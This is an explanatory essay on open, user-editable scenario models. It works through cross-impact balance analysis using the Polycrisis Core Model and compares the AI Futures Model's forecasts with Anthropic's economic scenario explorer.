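# Open scenario models that anyone can edit: what they make possible and how they can mislead

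## What it means to open a scenario model

A scenario model is a set of rules that turns stated inputs into descriptions of possible futures. Researchers and governments use such models to think about energy supply, the climate, economic growth and the course of artificial intelligence (AI). Outcomes in these areas depend on many factors, only some of which can be determined from past data, so someone has to judge the rest. Usually a model's builders make those judgments and everyone else reads the results, but some groups now let readers enter their own numbers and rerun the model.

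The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes with a website where anyone can estimate when AI might reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, includes an Econ Scenario Explorer, where visitors enter their expectations about AI and see what the American economy would look like in 2030 if they were right. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has promised to open its Polycrisis Core Model, which combines more than 1,800 judgments about how eleven global systems, from food to world order, affect one another.

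### A school fair in three inputs

Suppose a parents' committee wants to know how much money a school fair might raise. It writes down three inputs: 400 people come on a dry day, half as many come if it rains, and each visitor spends $5. The rule is to multiply the number of visitors by the amount each spends, which gives $2,000 in dry weather and $1,000 in rain.

Each of those two outcomes is a scenario, a description of one possible future, which need not come with a probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. The committee could make one by putting the chance of rain at 30 percent, which gives average takings of $1,700, but it can't get that probability from its three inputs. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, says in its *Glossary* that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek,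 Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind Anthropic's page, also attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios. Other model builders do make forecasts. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), the Cascade Institute's technical synopsis, calls the stable outcomes of its model "the world's most probable futures", and the AI Futures Project presents its dates as forecasts.

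The IPCC also requires a scenario to be plausible and its assumptions to be consistent with one another. People can disagree about plausibility too. Some of the economists who reviewed Anthropic's model thought its extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The Open Energy Modelling Initiative records both the IPCC's definition and a looser one that energy modellers use, in which a scenario is a dataset and changing any parameter makes a new one. A visitor who changes one number on a web page has therefore made a new scenario in the looser sense, but has made one in the IPCC's sense only if the new number still fits with the others.

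A judgment is an input that a person assesses rather than measures directly. The committee can read the $5 off last year's till receipts, but if it has not rained on the fair for years, "half stay home" is a judgment. Judgments can be informed by evidence and experience. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, a short explanation of the method behind its model, lists literature reviews, consultations with experts and "experienced estimation" among the sources of judgments.

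A model's structure determines which inputs exist and how they combine. In the committee's structure, rain reduces the number of visitors but does not change how much each one spends. Perhaps the 200 people who come on a wet day crowd into the café and spend $7 each, which would raise $1,400. A user can reach that total by lowering the share who stay home to 30 percent, but the model will then show 280 visitors when only 200 came. To represent the café correctly, someone has to add a fourth input for spending per visitor on wet days.

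*A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (DeCarolis, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) makes the same division between data and structure for large energy models. The structure includes the forces assumed to drive change (such as cost minimisation), the equations that express those forces, and the code that carries out the equations. Revising the structure can mean changing the set of systems in the model. The Cascade Institute's explanation of its method describes a model of ten global systems, and the August 2025 version has eleven.

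### Six degrees of openness

Publishers can open a model to different degrees. The table lists them from least to most access, using the school fair as the example.

| Degree | What the committee offers | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | A notice: $2,000 if dry, $1,000 if wet | Others can quote the result and later compare it with the takings |
| Published method and reasons | The rule, the inputs and the case for "half" | Others can dispute a particular assumption |
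| Published code and data | The spreadsheet and till receipts, with permission to reuse them | People with the skills can repeat the calculation and look for errors |
| A version anyone can run | A web page that does the sum | A parent without a spreadsheet program can obtain the result herself |
| A version anyone can edit | The same page with the three inputs unlocked | She can enter "three-quarters stay home" and see $500 |
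| A version that collects entries | A page that stores every parent's numbers | The committee can see where parents disagree, and by how much |

Most observers rely on a model's outputs and the descriptions attached to them, as DeCarolis and colleagues observe. Publishing the method and the reasoning as well makes a study transparent, which *Performing energy modelling exercises in a transparent way* (2018) defines as allowing a reader to trace every assumption. The same paper reserves "openness" for studies that also give access to the code and data, and warns that neither transparency nor openness guarantees reproducibility, meaning that others get the same result from the same inputs and rules. A transparent study may omit something the calculation needs, and an open one may contain more files than a reader can sort through.

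Permission to reuse a model matters as much as access to it. *Opening the black box of energy modelling* (2017) counts code, data and models as open only if they carry a common licence that allows reuse without undue restrictions. It traces open energy modelling to the release of the Balmorel model in March 2001. Balmorel had no licence until 2017, so for sixteen years people could obtain it without written terms for its use.

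Anthropic's page comes close to collecting entries. It lets visitors compare their expectations with those of 10,980 American adults, but those answers came from a survey that the company ran with the polling firm Morning Consult, not from the page's visitors. Survey organisers can aim for a representative sample instead of relying on whoever visits a web page.

### Why an editable model is not a wiki

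A user who edits an open scenario model normally changes only a private copy, whereas an edit to Wikipedia changes what the next reader sees. When a parent enters "three-quarters", her screen shows $500 for a wet day, but the next visitor still finds "half" and $1,000. The committee's dated version, with the inputs it endorses, is the reference version. The values a visitor first sees are the defaults, and the parent's $500 comes from an altered run.

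A scenario model's date matters because authors revise their models. In August 2025, Homer-Dixon and colleagues counted about ten thousand starting combinations that lead to the one good future in the Polycrisis Core Model. *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) gave 51,733 in April 2026, and Homer-Dixon's August 2026 slides of the same title give roughly 67,000. Someone who quotes "the model" without a date could mean any of these.

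Outsiders can still influence a reference version, but more slowly. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier web model from a research group that studies trends in AI, invites readers to contact its developers or raise an issue in its public code repository. The developers then decide what to change. Outsiders can also adapt someone else's model to create their own. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* page describes the aim of providing an "open, modifiable base model" for other research groups and communities. A group that adapted it could publish a reference version under its own name and give its own reasons.

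### Two hard cases

An open model is one whose inputs, rules and reasons are public so that others can run it. A web page with sliders and hidden equations is therefore not an open model, nor an editable one in the sense used here, even if a visitor can move every slider. For the school fair, hiding the equations would hardly matter, because a curious parent would soon notice that doubling the visitors doubles the takings, and could work out the rule by trial and error. Trial and error becomes hopeless with dozens of interacting inputs, and even with three it would never reveal the committee's reason for choosing "half".

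Anthropic avoids the problem by publishing the equations in the technical report. One number in the report measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, cite the earlier studies they took it from, and add that published estimates range from below one to above one. None of the five questions on the web page is about this number, so a visitor would have to open the report to find it and challenge it.

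Published code that only specialists can run is harder to classify. The US Energy Information Administration produces its *Annual Energy Outlook* with the National Energy Modeling System, whose code is public. DeCarolis and colleagues, who work at the agency, concede that it "remains difficult to understand and use". Thirty years of development have left a mixture of programming languages and workflows, and scenarios can be difficult to set up and run. The model is open to other energy modellers, who can edit it with enough effort, but for the public it amounts to published results with extensive documentation. Calling a model "open" therefore requires specifying to whom. The steps in the table also don't always depend on the ones before them, since a slider page can offer editing without reasons, and an agency can offer code without a version that ordinary people can run.

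### What the Cascade Institute promises

The Cascade Institute has made an unusually explicit case for opening a scenario model. In August 2025 Thomas Homer-Dixon, who founded and directs the institute, and his colleagues wrote that "anyone will be able to access the matrix online, enter their own judgments" and compare the results with the team's. The matrix is the table that holds the judgments. In April 2026 Homer-Dixon described the model, the PCM, as "legible and corrigible". It was legible, he wrote, because "people without specialized expertise can grasp the PCM's judgments and mathematical logic", unlike older world models, which demand calculus. It would be corrigible because the institute would publish the table and the reasons for each score, so that interested people could run the model on their own assumptions. He concluded that the model would in this way "help democratize humanity's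 decision making about its complex challenges".

Much of this had not yet been done when Homer-Dixon promised it. The August 2025 synopsis includes the full table for that version in an appendix, so readers could copy out the numbers, but the reasons for them were to come later. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a webinar he gave in November 2025, mentions 200 pages of research and rationale awaiting release, and his April 2026 slides still describe publication as something to come.

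The promise contains four separate claims: others can check the model, test it and add their views, and decisions will become more democratic as a result. To check the model, people need its reasons and data in a form they can get through. The arithmetic of the Polycrisis Core Model is mostly addition, so Homer-Dixon has a good case for calling it legible. But a reader who gave one minute to each of its 1,832 judgments would need about thirty hours before opening the 200 pages of rationale. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (2020) notes that outsiders with public code and data can reproduce a result and still not understand the model, unless somebody has documented it well.

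Testing goes further than checking, because a model with correct arithmetic may still depend on one doubtful number. A tester changes the number and sees whether the conclusion holds. Homer-Dixon and colleagues believe that errors in their scores are generally unbiased and will tend to cancel out, and anyone with an editable version could test that. The team has already replaced the whole table once, with scores produced by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Homer-Dixon reports in the August 2026 slides that Claude agreed exactly with 40 percent of the team's scores and came within one point on 86 percent. Claude's table led to six stable futures, compared with the team's ten, and one of the six was nearly identical to the team's good one. That is encouraging about the scores, but the team had first trained Claude on the model's structure, so the exercise doesn't show whether a different choice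 of systems would have produced the same good future.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues accept that their team "cannot reflect all worldviews". An editable version would let a reader enter numbers that reflect her own worldview, but they would stay in her private copy. They would add to the range of publicly available views only if somebody collected them or she published her version.

The claim about democracy is the hardest to meet, because decision-makers would have to take notice of the entries, and the contributors would have to include more than the few people with an afternoon to spare. Also, not every political disagreement is about causes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may reach different conclusions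 because they weigh risks and benefits differently. The Cascade team has also made judgments of this kind. Its April 2026 slides rate each condition of the world for wellbeing from 0 to 4, giving "guided growth" of the economy a 4 and "managed economic contraction" a 2. These ratings affect which futures count as good, but not which ones turn out to be stable. Someone who favours a smaller economy could therefore accept all 1,832 causal judgments and still reject the ratings.

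### Misreading and misuse

Misreading is an honest mistake. A parent sees $1,000 on the committee's page and thinks it is the amount the committee expects, or sees a screenshot of an altered run and thinks it is the committee's own result. Authors' wording can make such mistakes more likely. In slides from April 2026, Homer-Dixon says that the model's good future "is real", but the analysis showed only that, given the team's judgments, the parts of that future would support one another.

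Misuse involves intent. A parent who wants the fair held outdoors might set the rain loss to zero and circulate "$2,000 in any weather, according to the committee's model", giving his own input the committee's authority. It is hard to block him without also blocking the honest tester, since both need to change a number and see what happens. In discussing the risks of their own model, Homer-Dixon and colleagues cover somewhat arbitrary assumptions, the influence of the team's values, and the nuance lost when an expert's intuition becomes a number. These risks all concern the scores the team chose. They do not discuss what others might do with the results after changing those scores.

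## How a table of judgments produces scenarios

In the school fair model, influence runs in only one direction, as when rain keeps visitors at home. The systems in the Polycrisis Core Model affect one another. A weak economy can undermine a democracy, and a failing democracy can weaken the economy further, so nobody can determine the state of one before knowing the state of the other. Cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis handles such mutual influence when much of the evidence is expert judgment.

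Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed CIB in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. It descends from cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Hayward introduced in 1968. In both, experts judge how each factor affects the others, and a calculation combines their answers. In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009), Weimer-Jehle recalls critics who objected to building complex calculations on expert opinion, but CIB needs only addition and comparison.

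### Scoring the influences

A CIB model divides a system into parts, called descriptors, and gives each one a short list of possible states. In the Polycrisis Core Model, for instance, the states of the health descriptor are a low, medium or high burden of disease. The modellers score how far each state would inhibit or promote each state of every other descriptor, from −3 to +3, and enter the scores in a matrix. The Cascade team gave a +3 to the influence of "nonocracy", meaning widespread state failure, on the fragmentation of the world order.

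The scores that one state gives to all the states of another descriptor form a group, and in the Cascade model each group must sum to zero. If the team scores one outcome +3, it has to spread −3 over the alternatives. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) presents this as a critical requirement, a "conservation of confidence". Weimer-Jehle only recommends it, and he proved that it makes no difference to the results. Adding one point to every score in a group raises all the states of the receiving descriptor equally, so their ranking stays the same. Doubling every score in the matrix doesn't change the results either. The zero-sum rule is useful because it makes the scorers think about alternatives, but it does not make the output more reliable.

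Sources differ on what a score measures. Weimer-Jehle's scores express the strength of an influence, and the Cascade Institute's short explanation of the method refers to the extent of promotion or inhibition. In the April 2026 slides, however, Homer-Dixon defines a score as the team's level of confidence that the influence exists. The arithmetic is the same under both definitions, but the sums mean different things. If scores measure confidence, three hunches at +1 count as much as one well-documented effect at +3, even if the documented effect is small. A zero is also ambiguous, because the team may have found no influence, found influences that cancel out, or been too uncertain to choose. Anyone who wants to replace a zero would need the written reasons to know which of these it meant.

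### A matrix small enough to check by hand

Homer-Dixon's slides include an invented matrix with three descriptors. Descriptors 1 and 2 have two states each and descriptor 3 has three, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 scenarios. Each row lists the influence of one state on the states named at the top.

| | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B | 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1A** | | | 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
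| **1B** | | | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **2A** | 1 | −1 | | | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **2B** | 0 | 0 | | | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **3A** | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| **3B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| **3C** | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | | | |

The slides test the scenario (B,A,C), in which descriptor 1 is in state B, descriptor 2 in A and descriptor 3 in C. To test it, add up the three rows for those states:

- Descriptor 1 receives 1 + 2 = 3 for A and −1 − 2 = −3 for B.
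- Descriptor 2 receives 1 for A and −1 for B.
- Descriptor 3 receives 0 + 2 = 2 for A, −1 − 1 = −2 for B and 1 − 1 = 0 for C.

These sums are the impact totals. Descriptor 2 is in the state with its highest total, but descriptors 1 and 3 are not, so the scenario is inconsistent.

A consistent scenario is one in which every descriptor is in the state that the others favour most. Write Cᵢⱼ(k, l) for the score that state k of descriptor i gives to state l of descriptor j, and zᵢ for the state of descriptor i in the scenario. The scenario is consistent if

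Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

for every descriptor j and every state l that it could be in. The "≥" means that a state passes the test even if another state ties with it.

Only two of the 12 scenarios pass. Descriptor 2 must be in state A, because both states of descriptor 1 favour A and descriptor 3 has no influence on descriptor 2. If descriptor 1 is also in A, the totals for states A, B and C of descriptor 3 are 1, −3 and 2, so descriptor 3 must be in C. That state favours A for descriptor 1, so (A,A,C) passes. If descriptor 1 is in B, the totals for descriptor 3 are 2, −2 and 0, so descriptor 3 must be in A. The totals for descriptor 1 are then −2 for A and 2 for B, so it stays in B and (B,A,A) passes.

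The test can reveal connections that nobody entered. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances can each approve of a statement, reject it or be indifferent. Two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. Two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion in both combinations, although neither directly influences the other.

### What happens to the other ten

Ten scenarios in the small matrix fail the consistency test. CIB users trace where these scenarios lead with a succession rule, which repeatedly moves inconsistent descriptors towards the states with the highest totals. Under the global rule, all inconsistent descriptors move at the same time. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which applies CIB to energy planning, treats the global rule as the standard procedure. Under the local rule, only the descriptor with the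 largest gap between its highest total and its current one moves. Weimer-Jehle's rationale for the local rule is that the part of a system under the greatest pressure reacts first.

The choice of rule decides the fate of (B,A,C). Descriptor 1 has a gap of 3 − (−3) = 6 and descriptor 3 a gap of 2 − 0 = 2. (The slide attributes the smaller gap to descriptor 2, which is a slip.) The local rule therefore moves descriptor 1 from B to A and arrives at (A,A,C), which is consistent:

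(B,A,C) → (A,A,C)

The global rule moves descriptors 1 and 3 together, and the result is inconsistent. The next step moves both of them back:

(B,A,C) → (A,A,A) → (B,A,C) → …

So the scenario that Homer-Dixon uses to illustrate how succession reaches consistency never gets there under the standard rule.

A consistent scenario's weight is the number of starting scenarios that end in it, including itself. The next table shows where each of the 12 scenarios ends if a descriptor keeps its current state when its states tie for the highest total.

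| Ends in | Local rule | Global rule |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A,C) | 5: (A,A,C), (A,A,B), (A,B,B), (A,B,C), (B,A,C) | 2: (A,A,C), (A,A,B) |
| (B,A,A) | 7: (B,A,A), (A,A,A), (A,B,A), (B,A,B), (B,B,A), (B,B,B), (B,B,C) | 4: (B,A,A), (A,B,A), (B,B,A), (B,B,B) |
| Loop between (A,A,A) and (B,A,C) | None | 6: (A,A,A), (B,A,C), (A,B,B), (A,B,C), (B,A,B), (B,B,C) |

Changing the rule more than doubles the weight of (A,A,C), even though the judgments stay the same. Weimer-Jehle states more generally that all the rules he describes lead to the same consistent scenarios, but the weights and loops can differ. The way a program resolves ties can also change the results. When descriptors 2 and 3 are both in B, the two states of descriptor 1 tie at zero. Under the global rule, seven scenarios would enter the loop if the program always chose A in this tie, and five would if it always chose B. Under the local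 rule, the choice would not change the results.

*Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis*, the account of Homer-Dixon's November 2025 webinar, describes succession as an analogue of time in an essentially instantaneous model, so succession steps are not years. Other researchers have built versions of CIB with explicit time periods. Ross (2026) develops one in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, but cautions that it is still "structured expert judgement stepped through time", with no validated link to observed data.

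### Width, depth and a narrow lead

Homer-Dixon compares each consistent scenario to a basin that a ball can roll into. He treats weight as an indicator of the basin's width and uses the total impact score for its depth, which represents the scenario's resistance to disturbance. The total impact score is the sum of the impact totals for the states in the scenario. In the small matrix, (A,A,C) scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 and (B,A,A) scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, so (A,A,C) would be the deeper basin.

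A scenario with a high total impact score can still have a weak point. In (A,A,C), C leads A by only 2 to 1 for descriptor 3, so a shift of just over one point between them would make the scenario inconsistent. The narrowest lead in (B,A,A) is two points. Weimer-Jehle calls a scenario's narrowest lead its consistency value. By this measure (B,A,A) ranks above (A,A,C), the reverse of their order by total impact score.

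The same reversal occurs in version 2.5 of the Polycrisis Core Model, from August 2025. The collapse scenario, "Mad Max", has the highest total impact score, 116, but a consistency value of 1. The good future, "Hope", has the highest consistency value, 2, but a total impact score of 81. Which scenario is more stable therefore depends on whether a disturbance affects the whole system or a single descriptor.

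### From 12 scenarios to 4.05 million

The same arithmetic applies to the Polycrisis Core Model, which has 11 descriptors. Five are social (the economy, type of government, world order, inequality and conflict) and six are material (energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology). Together, the 11 descriptors have 45 states. Five of the 11 have five states each, two have four and four have three, which gives 5⁵ × 4² × 3⁴ = 4,050,000 scenarios.

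A full table of 45 rows and 45 columns would have 2,025 cells. Removing the 193 in which a descriptor would influence itself leaves the 1,832 judgments that the team reports, including the zeros. These judgments fall into 450 groups that each sum to zero, so the last score in every group follows from the others. The team could therefore choose only 1,382 scores freely, about a quarter fewer than the reported total.

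In version 2.5, 11 of the 4.05 million scenarios were consistent. Homer-Dixon and colleagues found them with ScenarioWizard, the standard software for CIB, and published its output in an appendix. Nine describe what the team calls "Illiberal Decline", with low growth, high inequality and some form of armed conflict or widespread violence. The other two are called "Mad Max" and "Hope".

The appendix also shows how little the nine differ. All of them have a consistency value of 0, which means that at least one descriptor ties with an alternative. Two of the scenarios with rival blocs differ only in the climate, which warms by 2.5 to 4 degrees in one and by more than 4 degrees in the other. The ten other descriptors are in the same states in both, so the climate receives the same totals, and both scenarios can pass the test only if those two climate states tie. Another pair differs only in the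 climate, a third pair only in the type of government, and a group of three only in the kind of conflict. Counting tied variants as one reduces the 11 scenarios to six. The team also merges the nine in its summary because they are so similar, and describes three main futures.

Not every scenario reached one of the 11 consistent ones. Homer-Dixon and colleagues say that succession takes each inconsistent scenario to its closest consistent one, but the 11 weights in the appendix add up to 3,590,253, which leaves out 459,747 scenarios, or 11 percent of the total. Weimer-Jehle proved that succession always ends in either a consistent scenario or a loop, so these presumably ended in loops, as half of the small matrix's scenarios did under the same global rule.

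### Why the Hope scenario grew

The next table sets Hope's changing weight beside the succession rule and the other results reported each time.

| Date | Succession rule | Consistent scenarios | Weight of Hope | Weight of Mad Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (version 2.5) | Global | 11 | 11,118 | 539,844 |
| November 2025 (webinar) | Not stated | 11 | About 100,000 | About 500,000 |
| April 2026 (version 3.0) | Allowed-local | 11 | 51,733 | 688,451 |
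| August 2026 (presentation) | Not stated | 10 | About 67,000 | 677,000 (as "Collapse") |

The new rule is an obvious candidate to explain the increase between versions 2.5 and 3.0. "Allowed-local" works like the local rule, except that a descriptor can make only the moves the team has specified in advance. The climate, for example, cannot jump from less than 2.5 degrees of warming to more than 4 without passing through the range in between. Updating one descriptor at a time resolved all the loops in the small matrix. If it also resolved a tenth of the 459,747 scenarios left over in version 2.5, and those went to Hope, they would more than account for the extra 40,615. Homer-Dixon said at the webinar that succession rules are very important and affect the outcomes.

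But the published results show that the judgments changed as well. A scenario's total impact score is a sum of entries in the matrix, so it cannot depend on the succession rule. Hope consists of the same 11 states in both versions (apart from a "green-tech" breakthrough that became "clean-tech"), yet its score rose from 81 to 85. Mad Max's energy state changed from a low-carbon contraction in version 2.5 to mostly fossil fuels in version 3.0. Changing the succession rule cannot make an inconsistent scenario consistent, so the team must have revised some scores or redefined some states.

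These figures don't show how much of Hope's growth came from the new rule and how much from the new judgments. To separate the two effects, the team would have to run both matrices under both rules and compare the four results. The slides show only the result for the new matrix under the new rule.

The drop from 11 consistent scenarios to ten by August 2026 cannot come from the succession rule either. Homer-Dixon's August 2026 slides still list 1,832 judgments and 4.05 million scenarios, which suggests that the table kept its size while some of its contents changed. If version 3.0 had ties like those in version 2.5, a small revision that broke one of them could have removed a scenario. So could a different convention for counting ties.

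The choice of rule also matters for policy, because the team uses the basin to look for policy targets. In April, Homer-Dixon reported that one of the scenarios leading to Hope lay only two material and two social steps from the current state of the world. In August he called each of the roughly 67,000 such scenarios a possible policy target for 2040, from which self-reinforcing processes should carry the world the rest of the way. In the small matrix, a planner who wanted to reach (A,A,C) could stop at (B,A,C) under the local rule, but under the global rule (B,A,C) leads into a loop. It would be worth checking that a target leads to Hope under more than one rule before anyone adopts it.

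### What has been released and what a user can edit

By August 2026 the Cascade Institute had released enough for outsiders to experiment with an old version of the model, but not to reproduce the current one. The synopsis shows the version 2.5 matrix as an image, so a user has to type in the 1,832 scores. These may not be the right scores, because the ScenarioWizard output for version 2.5 lists its source file as "PCM2.0". A user could settle this by running the typed matrix and comparing the 11 results and their weights with those in the appendix.

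The April slides show the version 3.0 matrix only as a picture, without the reasons for its scores. The second-to-last slide of the August presentation is still headed "Coming soon", and Homer-Dixon and colleagues' web page for the project lists no matrix file, codebook or software to download. The Polycrisis Core Model is not an open model in the sense used here until those reasons are public, although people can already edit a copy of its 2025 scores.

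Part of the succession rule is also missing. The April slides illustrate the allowed moves for four descriptors (climate, health, transport and the economy). To reproduce the weight of 51,733, a reader would need the lists for the other seven and would need to know what happens when the favoured state is two moves away. The program might move the descriptor to the state in between, or it might leave it alone and try the next most inconsistent descriptor. In the second case, some scenarios could get stuck before they became consistent.

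General-purpose CIB software is easier to find. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, maintains ScenarioWizard and provides it on the method's homepage. The *PyCIB Cross-Impact Balance (CIB) Analysis Package*, which Ross describes as open source, does the same basic work in Python. It checks consistency, follows succession and, where the number of combinations allows, lists all consistent scenarios. It can also run a model many times with random variations. PyCIB counts ties as consistent and treats totals within a small numerical tolerance as ties. Anyone comparing results from the two programs should first check that they handle ties the same way.

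With either program and the version 2.5 matrix, a user can change any score, including those in the small matrix, and see whether the consistent scenarios remain consistent. She can also add a state or remove a descriptor, though each new state needs scores for its influence on every state of the ten other descriptors and for their influence on it. A fourth climate state would need 84 new scores, 42 in each direction. Interactions take even more work to represent because CIB adds up separate influences. If a food crisis and a war together would do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, no single score can express that. Weimer-Jehle proved that a CIB matrix can represent any such combination, but it may need auxiliary descriptors and states.

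## What users can and cannot change in models of AI's future

Users can replace any judgment in a cross-impact matrix because the judgments are all entries in a table. Models of AI's future mostly consist of equations, and their builders decide which numbers the public can change through sliders or questions. The next table compares three designs.

| | What the user edits | What stays fixed | What comes out |
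|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Futures Model** | Estimates of how fast AI is improving and how much it speeds up research | The chain from research to capability, and what the chain leaves out | Dates for milestones up to superintelligence |
| **Econ Scenario Explorer** | Five expectations about AI in 2030 | The equations of the economy | American output, incomes and jobs in 2030 |
| **Map of AI Futures** | The probability of each answer to a series of questions | The questions and their order, unless the user copies the code | Probabilities of good, ambiguous and bad outcomes |

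### From computing power to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model simulates a feedback loop inside a leading AI company, starting from forecasts of the company's computing power and research staff. The staff write code and run experiments with help from AI. What they learn improves the company's software, so the same computing power trains a more capable AI, which then does more of the research. The model multiplies the computing power used for training by the efficiency of the software to get "effective compute", which determines how capable the AI is. The loop is held back because good ideas become harder to find and because experiments need computing power, which better coding does not supply.

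The model gives dates for several milestones. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, so the company no longer needs human researchers. An artificial superintelligence outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional.

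The December 2025 version estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive by extending a trend from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the AI completes at a given success rate. The inputs included how fast the horizon doubles, whether doublings get easier or harder, and how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project saw huge weaknesses in this method, because it was unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. It added two alternatives, which users can choose from a dropdown menu. One extends the trend in the leading AI company's revenue. The other, now the default, extends the trend in "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

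The project also published a simple version of the uplift method with only three inputs: today's uplift U₀, the uplift U* that would correspond to an Automated Coder, and the doubling time T. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the trend applies to the amount above 1:

time to Automated Coder = T × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, put today's uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. A user who prefers a doubling time of 3.6 months, the pace suggested by surveys of Anthropic's employees, would get November 2027, though the project suspects those employees overestimate their uplift. In the full model, users don't enter the required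 uplift. It is calculated from the other inputs and is 32 in the median case.

Progress after the Automated Coder depends heavily on research taste. Three inputs determine whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before: how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later one takes 70 percent as long as the last, any number of doublings fits into 40 months. If each takes 20 percent longer, the tenth alone takes more than five years. In the original version, with the inputs of Eli Lifland, another author, doublings slowed down in the median case but sped up in 38 percent of the simulations. These figures count only improvements in taste, while the full model also includes growing computing power and better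 coding.

The model's authors disagree about these inputs. Kokotajlo sets the speed at which AI's taste improves at 3, Brendan Halstead at 2.69 and Lifland at 2.3. The AI Futures Project has called this the biggest source of the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the period after the Automated Coder. Choosing the website's defaults therefore means choosing whose estimates to show. The website originally opened with Lifland's median estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the project switched to Kokotajlo's after newspapers mistook the displayed dates for his.

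Public tools for adjusting such models go back to 2023, when Epoch AI built an online playground for the Full Takeoff Model of Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Users could enter the model's parameters and see graphs and tables of the results. The site also reported results for 10,000 different sets of parameter values. One of the central inputs was the amount of computing power needed to automate all productive tasks with 2022 software. Users had to judge that number for themselves, whereas the AI Futures Model calculates the effective compute needed for its first milestone from recent trends.

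### Five questions about the American economy

Anthropic's explorer starts where the AI Futures Model ends. Visitors state how capable AI will be, and the model calculates how that would affect the economy. Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, performed by either workers or capital (machines and software). In the model, AI affects only knowledge work, which they define as management, professional, sales and office jobs, together 62.4 percent of employment. In a task like contract review, AI can either help the worker or replace her.

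The explorer's five questions cover AI's capabilities, its adoption, its autonomy, the productivity it adds, and the time displaced workers need to adjust. The table shows these inputs for the three ready-made scenarios, along with the results for the start of 2030. The months in the adjustment row come from the rule Korinek and colleagues used to translate survey answers into their model, in which a normal job search takes three months.

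| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: how often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Autonomy: share of that use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity: gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Adjustment: time to find a job in a new occupation | 3 months | About 6 months | About 13 months |
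| **GDP, compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth per year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Labour's share of income** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| **Unemployment, knowledge workers** | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Without AI, the same model gives growth of 2 percent a year, a labour share of 60 percent and unemployment of 3.8 percent.

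In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and people use it for those tasks 40 percent of the time, so it is used in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of all work. The gain of 57 percent is 0.45 on the model's logarithmic scale. Since labour accounts for 60 percent of costs, productivity across the economy rises by 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because AI increases the return on capital, which attracts investment and leaves the capital stock 13.8 percent larger than it would have been.

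Labour's share of income falls because, when a contract review is automated, the whole wage for it goes to the owners of capital, however little the automation saves. Unemployment rises because wages in knowledge work adjust slowly, so firms lay people off, and those people need time to find jobs elsewhere. In the extreme scenario, pay ends up 11.5 percent lower in knowledge work and 34 percent higher in other occupations than without AI. Total labour income hardly changes, so nearly all the extra output goes to capital.

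The equations always multiply capabilities by adoption. A visitor who expects AI to affect 60 percent of tasks but people to use it only 20 percent of the time gets 12 percent, the same product as in the substantial scenario. The model therefore gives her nearly the same economy in 2030, even though she has described highly capable AI that people seldom use.

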